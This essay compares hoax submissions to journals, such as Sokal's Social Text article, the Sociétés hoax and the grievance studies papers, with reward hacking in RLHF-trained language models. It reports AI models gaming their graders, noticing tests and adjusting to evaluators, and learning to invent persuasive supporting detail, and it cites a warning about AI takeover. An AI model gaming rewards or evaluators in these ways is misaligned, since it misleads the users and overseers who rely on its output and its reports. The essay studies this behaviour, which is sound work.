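# Hoax submissions tuned to gatekeepers' tastes as a model for reward hacking

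## How a text can win approval without being good

A hoax submission is a text that its author thinks worthless but sends to a magazine or journal to find out whether the editors will print it. Hoaxers raise their chances by writing what the editors already like. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Alan Sokal described his parody for the journal *Social Text* as a test of whether its editors would print nonsense if "it sounded good" and "flattered the editors' ideological preconceptions". Developers train chatbots partly on the approval of human raters, and a model can similarly learn to win that approval with text that is no more accurate or useful than before, and sometimes less. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

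Both cases have the same structure. Somebody wants quality, such as an essay worth reading or a true answer. Quality is hard to measure, so an *evaluator* (an editor, a peer reviewer, a paid rater, or a piece of software) scores the text, and the score serves as a *proxy* for quality. An evaluator who decides what to publish is a *gatekeeper*. The producer's reward depends on the score. If the evaluator also responds to things other than quality, the producer can raise the score by writing something better or by adding *bait content*, which means features the evaluator tends to favour whether or not they improve the text.

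*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, describes AI models that are learning to game their grading. At the lectures, in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on people's ratings, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

### Training on human approval

Christiano helped to invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large model prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model's continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. So developers first train the model on examples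 of questions with good answers, until it reliably answers in that format, and then apply RLHF.

The developers give the model a prompt and sample several answers, which differ because sampling involves chance. Human raters then compare the answers two at a time and mark the one they prefer.

People's judgements are expensive and noisy, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, point out. The developers therefore use the choices they have collected to fit a *reward model*, which predicts what raters would prefer. It is usually a copy of the same language model, adapted to put out a single number for any answer. The standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, is:

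P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50% if the two answers have equal scores, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores so that these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

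The data record which answer a rater chose, but not why. An entry looks the same whether the rater picked the answer because it was correct or because it was long and sounded confident. Any feature that helps predict the choice can therefore affect the score. Wang and colleagues give an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as examples of features that raters reliably rewarded and that a model can easily learn.

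What remains is to train the *policy*, which is the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model that is learning what to produce. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Then the loop runs again. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues set out, the algorithm maximises the average of:

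r(answer) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The second term penalises drifting too far from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model is only a rough guide. Lambert considers some over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF, since the score comes from a learned model of preferences rather than from what people actually want.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

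*Reward hacking* means getting a high score from the evaluator without doing what the evaluator meant the score to measure. The producer doesn't have to intend to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, took this view in late 2025 when it wrote about AI models that cheat on tests. It argued that a test's validity depends on whether solutions violate the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. Skalse and colleagues, as reported by Wang and colleagues, use a stricter, formal definition that counts something as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy makes the true result worse. A text that scores far above its merits but is still slightly better than average would meet only the looser definition.

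Developers have known about the problem since at least December 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that put collecting reward signals above every other measure of success. The Wikipedia article *Reward hacking* recounts a 2017 case that is closer to a hoax because people did the scoring. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the evaluators to be grasping it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points to documents accompanying recent frontier models, in which developers report that the models still reward hack.

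The economist Charles Goodhart stated the general principle in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The version people usually quote today, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

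*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a good measure can stop being good, and each has a counterpart in judging texts.

- **Regressional.** A high score is partly quality and partly error, so anyone who selects on the score selects for the error too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height does go with ability, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as impossible to avoid with any inexact measure.
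- **Extremal.** Hard optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the measure worked. A reward model has seen ordinary answers. Push a policy far enough and it may produce strange ones, and Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) because these happen to raise the score.
- **Causal.** The measure goes along with quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which also measured how true quality falls behind the score as training goes on, uses answer length to illustrate. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may come to favour length. A policy can then pad its answers, which makes them longer and no more informative.
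- **Adversarial.** Somebody with different aims knows the measure and works on it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

A deliberate hoax belongs under the last heading. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded the adversarial case from its results, saying that the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger models. Such strategies are now a practical concern. In another of his 2026 lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

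Still, the first three mechanisms need no adversary. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews the research on reward hacking and draws from it the shared finding that the gap between score and quality widens under pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. A hoaxer means to deceive, while most of what happens in AI training may involve no such wish. On this account, the comparison doesn't depend on the hoaxer's motive, because a hoax can reveal a weakness in the gatekeeper that other producers might hit upon innocently.

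### Hoaxer and policy, editor and reward model

The AI side of the following table comes from the RLHF literature. The pairing with hoaxes is an analogy, not a result from that literature.

| Part | Hoax submission | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Quality wanted | Writing worth publishing | Accurate and useful answers |
| Producer | Hoaxer | Policy |
| Evaluator | Editor or peer reviewer | Reward model, fitted to human raters' choices |
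| Proxy | The editor's or reviewer's verdict | The reward model's score |
| Reward | Acceptance | A change in the policy that makes similar answers more likely |
| Bait content | Opinions, themes and style that the editor likes | Length, confident tone, agreement with the user |

Hoaxes and reward hacking are most alike in what the evaluator fails to see. Wang and colleagues describe a reward model as compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, so that very different texts can get the same score, as in their example of a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument. An editor who can't follow the physics in a manuscript is in much the same position, since that editor can't tell a sound paper from a sham one if both are well written and agreeable.

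Other parts of the analogy fit less well. An editor judges a manuscript directly, whereas RLHF trains a reward model to predict human judgments and then uses its scores to train the policy. A trick can therefore work because the human raters have a weakness, or because the reward model predicts their judgments badly and has a weakness of its own. A high reward also changes the policy itself, so a trick that is rewarded early in training becomes habitual, but a hoaxer whose paper is accepted gets a publication and a story to tell, with more or less the same abilities as before.

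### Three ways of finding bait

A producer has to find out somehow what the evaluator likes. There are three routes, and they call for quite different amounts of cunning.

A text can win approval because its producer knows the evaluator's tastes beforehand and writes to them. Sokal's experiment worked this way and needed only one submission. The essay *demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* argues that language models can do this too, even without bad goals. They read about RLHF, reward models and safety tests in their original training data, so they can reason about what an evaluator is checking before they receive any score. Further training can strengthen this habit because such reasoning earns reward.

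A producer can learn what wins approval by trying something, seeing how it is received, and changing the next attempt. An author who revises a paper after each set of reviewers' comments does this, honestly or otherwise, and so does the policy in RLHF, over a very large number of answers. This process requires no theory of the evaluator. If flattering answers score a little better than plain ones, training makes flattery a little more common, and the effect accumulates.

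A text can win approval through selection among many attempts, without anything having to learn. The producer makes many texts and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. AI developers call this best-of-N sampling. As Lambert explains, the model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer, while the model itself stays the same. A hoaxer could do the same by writing many nonsense papers and submitting the one preferred by a friend who shares the editor's tastes. Even if every text is an honest attempt, selection favours those that happen to have features that please the evaluator without making the text better.

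In practice the three mix. For instance, developers can train a model on its own winning answers, which turns selection into feedback. But selection is the easiest to study alone, because simple arithmetic can show how it affects quality.

### A worked example

Suppose an editor scores texts by the rule

s = q + 2f

where q is quality and f is flattery of the editor's opinions. Both follow a standard normal distribution: the average is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and about two thirds of texts lie between −1 and +1. The editor does care about quality, but flattery counts double. A hundred texts arrive and the editor takes the one with the highest score. How good is it?

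If ρ is the correlation between quality and flattery, the variance of s is 1 + 4 + 4ρ, and its standard deviation is √(5 + 4ρ). The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √(5 + 4ρ).

Next, work out how much of a high score is down to quality. For each extra point of score, expected quality changes by the covariance of q and s divided by the variance of s, which is (1 + 2ρ)/(5 + 4ρ). Multiply the two results together and the winner's expected quality is:

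2.51 × (1 + 2ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ)

The same steps for flattery give 2.51 × (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ).

| Correlation of quality and flattery | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Winner's expected flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.61 | +1.12 | +2.24 |
| −0.5 | 4.34 | 0 | +2.17 |
| −0.8 | 3.36 | −1.12 | +2.24 |

If quality and flattery are uncorrelated, the editor still gets a decent text, with a quality 1.12 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 87% of all texts. Judging the same submissions on quality alone would have yielded 2.51, so the editor loses more than half of the possible gain by favoring flattery. This loss is only the regressional effect. It isn't reward hacking under the strict definition, because selection still improves quality.

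At a correlation of −0.5 between flattery and quality, an editor who reads a hundred texts and picks the clear winner gets, on average, the quality of a text drawn at random, even though the winner does flatter the editor and score highly. A negative correlation is plausible, since a writer who uses a page to agree with the editor has one page less for the argument, and checking the facts may remove exactly the claims the editor would have enjoyed.

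At −0.8, selecting by score does harm. The winner is worse than about 87% of texts, so the editor would do better to choose at random. More effort makes the result worse. With 1,000 texts, the expected maximum score rises to 3.24 standard deviations, but the winner's quality falls to −1.45.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study the same set-up, a measure equal to a goal plus a correlated error, both normally distributed. Their formula for very high scores contains the same ratio, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error. This makes the ratio positive whatever the correlation, so picking the top scorers improves quality on average. The editor here breaks that assumption, since 2f has a variance of 4 and q a variance of 1. Higher scores go with lower quality on average only if flattery sways the editor more than quality does and comes at quality's expense. Many real evaluators may not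 meet both conditions.

Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic, because extreme values are rare in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law, which makes huge values much more common. If the error's power-law tail is thicker than the goal's tail, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, even when the error is independent of the goal. An evaluator with one rare but enormous weakness might make errors of this kind.

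The texts so far differ by chance, but a hoaxer can choose the values. For example, a hoaxer could write a text with a quality of −3, worse than all but about one in 700, and flattery of 4.5. Its score would be −3 + (2 × 4.5) = 6, higher than the 5.61 expected from the best of a hundred honest, uncorrelated submissions.

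## Ern Malley, Social Text and Sociétés: hoaxes written to an editor's known taste

A hoaxer who wants to flatter an editor has to know what the editor likes, which is easy to learn from a magazine's back issues. The Ern Malley, *Social Text* and *Sociétés* hoaxers all wrote to a magazine's known taste and got into print at the first attempt.

### Ern Malley's poems

In 1943 two young Australian writers, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, made up a poet, Ern Malley, who had supposedly just died and left a pile of unpublished verse. Posing as his sister, they sent the poems to Max Harris, an editor of the modernist magazine *Angry Penguins*, which printed all 16 in 1944. McAuley and Stewart disliked this sort of poetry and wanted to know whether its admirers could tell it from nonsense.

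*Some Thoughts on “The Conceptual Penis as a Social Construct” Hoax* (Shermer and Sokal, 2017) quotes the Ern Malley hoaxers' account of their method. They took words and phrases from books opened at random and wove them into nonsensical sentences. They misquoted on purpose, made false allusions, and picked awkward rhymes from a rhyming dictionary.

The Australian press soon exposed the hoax, and Harris was ridiculed. The South Australian police then prosecuted him for publishing indecent matter, most of it by Malley, and the court fined him £5.

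Harris continued to defend the poems. The English critic Herbert Read told him that the hoaxers had drawn on unconscious sources of inspiration and unintentionally produced some genuine poetry. In a 2002 introduction that Shermer and Sokal cite, David Lehman concluded that "Crazy as it seems, the Malley poems do have merit".

This is less strange given how McAuley and Stewart worked. Their rules kept the poems from making sense but didn't prevent striking images. Combining phrases from unrelated books is quite a good way to produce such images, and surrealist poets had used chance in earnest for that purpose. McAuley and Stewart were also practised poets who chose which phrases to keep and how to join them, and they may have found it harder to write badly than they expected. If Harris was looking for surprising combinations of words, the poems may have pleased him because they contained them.

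So a hoax text can have merit that its writer never intended. The hoaxer's low opinion of it is also an evaluation, and can be as wrong as the editor's. Some of the poems' defenders aren't neutral. Harris had strong reasons to keep believing in Malley, and almost everyone who reads the poems now knows the story of the hoax, which may make the poems more appealing. But the hoax embarrasses the editor only if the poems are bad, and poetry has no agreed test for that.

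### How Sokal built his article

Sokal's 1996 article is a clearer case, because parts of it are wrong regardless of taste. "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" appeared in *Social Text*, a left-wing American journal of cultural studies. It claimed that quantum gravity, a still-speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, had progressive political implications.

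Sokal started with a theory of what editors would accept, taken from *Higher Superstition* (1994). In it, Paul Gross and Norman Levitt claimed that some humanities journals would publish anything with the right left-wing ideas and quotations from the right left-wing thinkers. Sokal turned this accusation into two conditions for his article, that it should sound good and that it should flatter the editors' preconceptions.

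Sokal worked backwards from quotations to make the article sound good. According to NZ Skeptics, he explained that he picked "the silliest quotes from the most prominent people" and invented an argument to link them. The article pairs the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan with topology and the philosopher Jacques Derrida with general relativity. All the works he cited were real, and the quotations were accurate. In *Afterword*, an essay he wrote after the hoax came out, Sokal lists other devices, including appeals to authority in place of logic and speculative theories passed off as established science. He also tried to write sentences with no meaning, but managed only a few because he "just didn't have the knack". He rewrote passages that seemed likely to reveal the hoax.

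Sokal often deliberately confused the technical and everyday senses of a word. In set theory, the axiom of equality states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements. The axiom of choice states that, for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Sokal's article connects the first to the liberal demand for social equality and the second to being "pro-choice" about abortion. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg points out other errors, such as the article's description of the theory of complex numbers as new and speculative, when it is well-established nineteenth-century mathematics. Sokal meant any undergraduate in physics or mathematics to see that the article was a spoof.

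Sokal put most of the flattery in the conclusion. He wrote that science must submit to political strategy to be "liberatory", and that postmodern science offers "powerful intellectual support for the progressive political project". He believed the editors liked the article because they liked this conclusion, and so felt no need to examine his argument for it.

Sokal had flattered one editor more personally. Looking back almost thirty years later, Bruce Robbins, the journal's coeditor at the time, counted nineteen mentions of Stanley Aronowitz, a sociologist and a founder of *Social Text*, in the article and its footnotes. Robbins wrote in *Belittled Magazine* that Aronowitz had pushed harder than anyone for the article's acceptance. The journal had no peer review and consulted no physicist. It accepted the article because all four people who read the manuscript were in favour.

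The question about Ern Malley comes up here too, since Robbins never accepted that the article was empty. In *On Being Hoaxed*, a 1996 draft for *Tikkun* magazine, he argued that missing the jokes in the footnotes didn't prove that the article had no argument. He cited *Newsweek*'s reminder that physicists themselves accept some very odd things about observers and electrons. This defense may apply to a few paragraphs, but not to the article's remarks on the axiom of choice.

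### Why the editors published it

Robbins and his coeditor Andrew Ross replied to Sokal in the July/August 1996 issue of *Lingua Franca*, the magazine in which Sokal had confessed. Ross had already posted an early version of the reply to a mailing list on 7 May, and Windward (1996) forwarded it to another list in *Re: Sokal article*.

In that version, Ross writes that the editors found the article "a little hokey" from the start. They took the unsolicited article for a professional scientist's earnest attempt to find support for his field in postmodern philosophy. They would have rejected it as sophomoric or outdated if a humanist or social scientist had sent it. They asked Sokal to remove much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes. He resisted, so they considered him a difficult author and neither accepted nor rejected the manuscript. Some months later, they began to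 put together a special issue on the "Science Wars", partly to see how scholars were responding to Gross and Levitt, and decided that the article would be acceptable there.

If Ross is right, much of Sokal's bait failed, because the editors wanted to cut the things he had put in to impress them. In *Alan Sokal's "Transgression"*, Aronowitz complained that Sokal had misjudged the journal altogether, and that anyone who thought its editors were deconstructionists who doubted the external world had misread seventeen years of back issues. On this account, the article got in because its author was a physicist who seemed to have come over to the editors' side. Robbins came close to admitting this when he wrote that they should have shown the piece to a physicist, and shouldn't have let it pass as one physicist's awkward but "politically convenient" opinion. So Sokal did flatter the editors, though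 perhaps more by being a physicist than by what he wrote. A hoaxer evidently doesn't need an accurate picture of the evaluator's taste, as long as one part of it is right.

The editors gave their account after the exposure, when it was less embarrassing to have disliked the hoax than to have loved it. Ross's description of the editors as reluctant is also hard to reconcile with the four favourable readings that Robbins remembers. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal added that parts of the chronology conflicted with letters and emails he had kept. But the editors also admit that they printed an article they thought poor because of who had sent it, an explanation that Sokal said might, if true, be "more damning than the incident itself". That makes their account somewhat more believable, since people don't usually invent excuses that make them look bad.

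Ross also defended the decision on principle, arguing that *Social Text* was a journal of political opinion with no referees, closer to the small independent reviews of the left than to a scientific periodical. He said the editors had printed the article as a "document" of how physicists take to philosophy, and that its being a parody hardly changed how interesting it was. In a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the literary scholar Franco Moretti replied that this explained why the editors hadn't checked the physics, since they were exhibiting a convert and didn't expect to learn anything from him.

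The defence affects whether Sokal's article counts as reward hacking. If reward hacking is defined by the evaluator's intent, a producer who meets a standard that was never about soundness hasn't cheated. But Robbins's concession undermines the defence, because no one would wish they had asked a physicist unless they cared whether the physics was right.

### Fish's objection about trust

Stanley Fish, an English professor who also ran the university press that published *Social Text*, thought Sokal was the real offender. In *Professor Sokal's Bad Joke*, an opinion piece for the *New York Times*, Fish (1996) argues that researchers have to take most of their facts, models and standards on faith, along with their colleagues' reports, and couldn't work together without such trust. In his view, Sokal exploited that trust by giving his article every mark of authenticity, including dozens of real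 footnotes, so that only a reader with a "deep and corrosive attitude of suspicion" could have caught him. Fish feared that journals would now adopt that attitude, and that this would do more lasting damage to scholarship than anything Sokal's targets had written.

Two philosophers, Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel, answered in Lingua Franca that Fish had the wrong kind of paper in mind. When a chemist reports an experiment, a referee generally can't repeat it and has to trust that the chemist did what the paper describes. Sokal instead offered a philosophical interpretation of some physics, and an editor can judge an argument without knowing whether its author believes it. Sokal had said much the same in his confession, noting that many journals deliberately hide the author's name from referees.

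Boghossian and Nagel seem to be right about the text, since anybody can look up what the axiom of choice says, but they overrate how obvious the nonsense was. Fish mentions physicists who took Sokal on faith and found his arguments plausible. Steve Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, admitted in his letter to *Lingua Franca* that he hadn't spotted the ruse either. He had assumed the author was a physicist who didn't know the history of physics. An argument that can be checked may still get past a reader who lacks the knowledge to check it. That reader can ask an expert or rely on the author's credentials, and the editors relied on the credentials. They could easily have asked a physicist, since Ross taught at New York University, as Sokal did.

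Fish's objection is stronger if we accept the editors' own account. If they printed the article as an example of what a physicist thinks, its value depended on Sokal's sincerity, which a reader has to take on trust. Even so, a physicist could have warned them that a colleague who wrote such an article was unlikely to mean what it said.

Boghossian and Nagel's distinction also applies to chatbots. A rater with the right training can check a proof that a model has written out in full. But if the model reports that it ran a program and got a certain result, the rater has to either believe the report or check other records.

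### An experiment without a control group

Sokal called his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled". He put the politics, the jargon, the famous names and his own job title into a single submission. An editor who cared only about politics would have accepted it, and so would an editor who cared only about having a physicist in the issue, so the acceptance doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

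Sokal's success in a single attempt is weak evidence of how often *Social Text* would print such articles. If the journal had accepted only one in twenty of them, he would still have had a 5% chance. By the usual statistical convention, his result is therefore compatible with any acceptance rate from 5% upwards.

In 2017, when other hoaxers placed a sham article about masculinity, Sokal described the control group that their test lacked. The hoaxers could have chosen a sample of lower-tier journals, sent the original article to a random half, and sent the rest an equally flimsy article with the opposite slant. The hoax blamed much of climate change on toxic masculinity, so Sokal's version would blame toxic femininity, citing discarded clothes and disposable nappies. Because the arguments would be equally weak, any difference in acceptance rates would measure the effect of the slant. Sokal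 guessed that the reversed article would have done worse, but he had not tested this. The same design can test the effect of an author's prestige if the experimenter changes the name and leaves the text alone.

After the hoax was exposed, Sokal sent *Social Text* his *Afterword*, setting out what he really thought about science and the left. According to Sokal, in *Papers by Alan Sokal on science, philosophy and culture*, the editors rejected it because it did not meet their intellectual standards. Robbins remembers being the only member of the collective who wanted to print it, and losing the argument after two three-hour meetings. The two submissions had the same author, journal and broad subject, but the second lacked the flattery. They are not a clean comparison, because by then the editors also had a separate reason to be annoyed with Sokal.

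Sokal later wrote that "not much can be deduced" from the mere fact of publication. In his view, it showed only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty by printing an article on physics that they couldn't understand, not that cultural studies was nonsense or even that its standards were generally lax.

### Sociétés and reviewers who share the taste

Outside review, the obvious remedy for what went wrong at *Social Text*, does not always stop a hoax. One got past the reviewers at the French sociology journal *Sociétés*.

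The journal's editor, Michel Maffesoli, had a gift for publicity and a style so distinctive that people call it "maffesolese". Two other sociologists, Manuel Quinon and Arnaud Saint-Martin, studied his writings thoroughly and then imitated them. As "Jean-Pierre Tremblay", they wrote ten pages about Autolib', a service that rented out small electric cars in Paris. *Automobilités postmodernes* (Tremblay, 2014) presents the car as heralding the passage from a modern to a postmodern "episteme", roughly an era's whole way of knowing things.

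The hoaxers knew which words would please Maffesoli. Retraction Watch's *So-kalled research French sociology journal retracts hoax article* (2015) explains that he considers the modern bad, so they presented the car as a return to the protection of the "primordial matrix" and quoted him liberally. They also included obvious jokes, some of which Crooked Timber retells. *Essence* is French for both "essence" and "petrol", so Tremblay calls the Autolib' an open car, "but not in essence because it is an electric car". The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman had described modernity as liquid, so Tremblay declares postmodernity gaseous.

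Two reviewers approved the article after what Crooked Timber describes as a swift evaluation. A month after it came out, Quinon and Saint-Martin revealed the hoax in a long essay attacking Maffesoli's sociology. In March 2015, Retraction Watch reported that the journal had retracted the article.

Fish could have argued more strongly from this case than from Sokal's, because the article's abstract promises in-depth fieldwork, which a reviewer has to take largely on trust. But any reader could see the pun about petrol.

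Extra reviewers help only if they notice things the editor would miss. Suppose an editor and two reviewers each have a 50% chance of being fooled by a sham article. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that it fools all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they have exactly the same taste, whatever fools the editor also fools the reviewers, and the chance stays at 50%. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, and at a journal that has grown up around one man's ideas, the chance is probably closer to 50% than to 12.5%. This is an inference, though, and a swift evaluation might just mean that nobody read the article properly.

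A similar hoax in 2016 makes shared taste a slightly more plausible explanation. The philosophers Anouk Barberousse and Philippe Huneman published 23 pages of deliberate nonsense in *Badiou Studies*, a peer-reviewed journal devoted to the French philosopher Alain Badiou, who sat on its editorial board. Sokal asked who could tell Badiou's thought from a meaningless pastiche if Badiou and his closest disciples couldn't.

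The reviewers at *Sociétés* may have made no mistake by their own standards. Quinon and Saint-Martin had set out to discredit Maffesoli's whole way of doing sociology. If they were right about it, a faithful imitation was about as good as the real thing and deserved the same verdict, and a more careful reader from the same school would have passed it too. The journal would have needed a sociologist skeptical of Maffesoli's approach to catch Tremblay's paper, whereas any competent physicist could have caught Sokal's errors.

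## The grievance studies papers: hoaxes revised with reviewers' comments

Sokal, McAuley and Stewart were published on their first attempt because they already knew what their editors liked. James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian began with a poor idea of what academic journals wanted. They revised their papers in response to rejections and reviewers' comments, and journals eventually began to accept them. Of the famous hoaxes, theirs is the most like training on feedback, although the three did not draw this analogy themselves.

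Lindsay had trained as a mathematician, Pluckrose was a British writer and magazine editor, and Boghossian taught philosophy at Portland State University. (The Paul Boghossian who answered Fish is a different philosopher.) In 2017 and 2018 they wrote 20 papers for journals on gender, race, sexuality and body weight, fields they nicknamed "grievance studies". They believed that scholars in these fields put politics ahead of truth, and that reviewers who shared those politics let bad work through.

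### The crude version fails

In May 2017, before Pluckrose joined them, Lindsay and Boghossian published "The Conceptual Penis as a Social Construct", the article on masculinity and climate change that led Sokal to describe a proper control group. It appeared in *Cogent Social Sciences*, which charged authors a fee and didn't specialise in gender studies. Lagerspetz (2020) notes that the two had already failed to place it in *NORMA*, a Nordic journal of masculinity studies.

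The authors later accepted much of the criticism. In *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), their account of the project in the online magazine Areo, they admit that the journal's low standards were by far the main reason it accepted the article. They therefore made it a rule for the new project to submit almost entirely to ranked, peer-reviewed journals, never pay to publish, and admit that a paper was a hoax if an editor or reviewer asked.

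The hoaxers wanted to know whether respected journals would publish obvious hoaxes and, if not, what they would publish. By November 2017 they had concluded that the journals would not publish obvious hoaxes. They wrote that nothing like "The Conceptual Penis" would have got into a highly regarded gender studies journal, and that they had been wrong to think otherwise. Al-Gharbi (2018) reports in *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* that, in film clips about the project, the hoaxers describe their first attempts as lazy, meaningless papers with the right buzzwords and a vague leaning towards social justice. Editors rejected every one out of hand, so the hoaxers still had to find out what the journals would accept.

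### Learning from the reviewers

The authors started each of the later papers with a conclusion they thought absurd or unethical, then searched the literature for support. All their citations were real. They complied with reviewers' comments and played up to whatever biases they were "explicitly told would help us be published". If a journal still rejected a paper, they could try another. *Men & Masculinities* rejected their study of the Hooters restaurant chain but told them that it would find a receptive audience elsewhere, and *Sex Roles* published it.

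At first, editors sent none of the authors' papers out for review. By the authors' own figures, the share rose to 94.4% after a few months and was 80% over the whole project. Eighty per cent of 20 papers is 16, but 94.4% requires at least 17 out of 18, so the higher figure probably counts submissions rather than papers. Lagerspetz, who worked from the reviews and letters the authors put online, found that only 11 of 19 manuscripts reached reviewers. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but Lagerspetz agrees that the authors learned fairly quickly.

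The hoaxers learned from a mixture of comments. For a paper on pornography, they invented a study in which four men watched 2,328 hours of it in a year and repeatedly took a test of their unconscious attitudes to women. One reviewer sensibly told them to cut the statistics, because quantitative analysis of four people makes no sense. The same reviewer wanted the paper to be about the researchers' self-discovery, since otherwise it would be "mansplaining". That request was closer to what the hoaxers had hoped to catch. A reviewer of another paper supplied a new term, "transhysteria", which the hoaxers adopted. A reviewer for *Fat Studies* objected to the colonial overtones of the phrase "final frontier".

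Lagerspetz counted 37 reviews, averaging 1,037 words, and 97 suggestions for further reading. One manuscript went through six reviews, and one of its reviewers said the author had been unusually conscientious in dealing with comments. The hoaxes gradually became harder to distinguish from serious papers, and in Lagerspetz's view the project ended up testing whether three people educated in neighbouring subjects could learn, with the reviewers' help, to write a credible paper.

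Reviewers' reports are a much richer signal than the bare choices used in RLHF, because they include reasons and often specify which books to cite. This may be how the hoaxers learned from a few dozen reports, when a policy needs a very large number of scored answers. They also worked about 155 hours a week between them, of which Lindsay did 90, according to the psychologist Cole (2023) in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*.

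The hoaxers had presented their output as a sign of low standards, since seven papers in seven years is often said to be enough for tenure. Cole replies that the average academic spends only 1.83 hours a week writing manuscripts, so the hoaxers' 155 hours equal the work of 84 academics. Making up data does save a great deal of time, but this comparison overstates the point because the hoaxers' hours included reading. Cole himself says that allowing for it would leave "well over 50".

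### "Dog Park"

The best-known paper was "Human Reactions to Rape Culture and Queer Performativity at Urban Dog Parks", a study set in Portland, Oregon. The hoaxers invented its author, Helen Wilson, along with her doctorate in feminist studies and her employer, the Portland Ungendering Research Initiative.

Wilson claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours in three dog parks, where she recorded the sexes of just under 10,000 dogs and watched what their owners did when one dog mounted another. The owners seemed more likely to step in when a male mounted another male than when he mounted a female. The paper argued from this that dog parks condone rape and offer lessons in how to train men out of sexual violence.

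In 2017, the authors sent "Human Reactions to Rape Culture and Queer Performativity at Urban Dog Parks in Portland ..." to *Gender, Place & Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography. One reviewer called it "a wonderful paper" and especially praised the fieldwork. A second asked for minor revisions. The authors say the only detail a reviewer questioned was the figure of one dog rape per hour reported by Helen Wilson, the paper's fictitious author.

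Lagerspetz found that the reviewers asked for more information about the methods and material, and that the next version described the data collection more precisely. An honest researcher would have gone back to her notes for the extra detail, but the hoaxers had none and had to invent it, so a sensible request for evidence made the fake more convincing. The same thing could happen in RLHF. If raters prefer answers with more supporting detail, a policy that can't check its facts can still learn to supply it.

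The journal published the paper online on 22 May 2018. Its editor had picked it as one of 12 lead articles for the journal's 25th anniversary.

The hoax was exposed because readers found the paper funny. A Twitter account called Real Peer Review, which collects what it considers shoddy scholarship, drew attention to it. Robby Soave, in Reason's *This Study, 'Rape Culture and Queer Performativity at Urban Dog Parks'*, wrote that he had suspected a hoax like Sokal's but that the study was genuine, and the magazine later corrected this. Toni Airaksinen, a reporter for Campus Reform, looked for Wilson's colleagues. According to al-Gharbi, she found none, the institute's website seemed to have gone up just before the paper came out, and none of the doctoral programmes in feminist studies that she asked could confirm having had Wilson as a student.

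The journal asked Wilson to prove her identity. Simple Justice's *Publius the Mutt* (2018) quotes Airaksinen's report that the publishers and editors then admitted Wilson might have misled them about her credentials. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter also began to investigate. The authors decided that forging documents would go too far and confessed to the newspaper in early August. They went public on 2 October, while several other papers were still under review.

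The retraction notice in *Gender, Place & Culture* cites a clause in which authors promise that they haven't fabricated an identity. The rest of the notice, which Why Evolution Is True's *Big academic scandal brewing* (2018) reproduces, adds that identity checks had shown the paper to be a hoax, but doesn't mention the dogs. Soave had read the paper with suspicion and still concluded that it was real, so reading the text evidently wasn't enough to identify the hoax.

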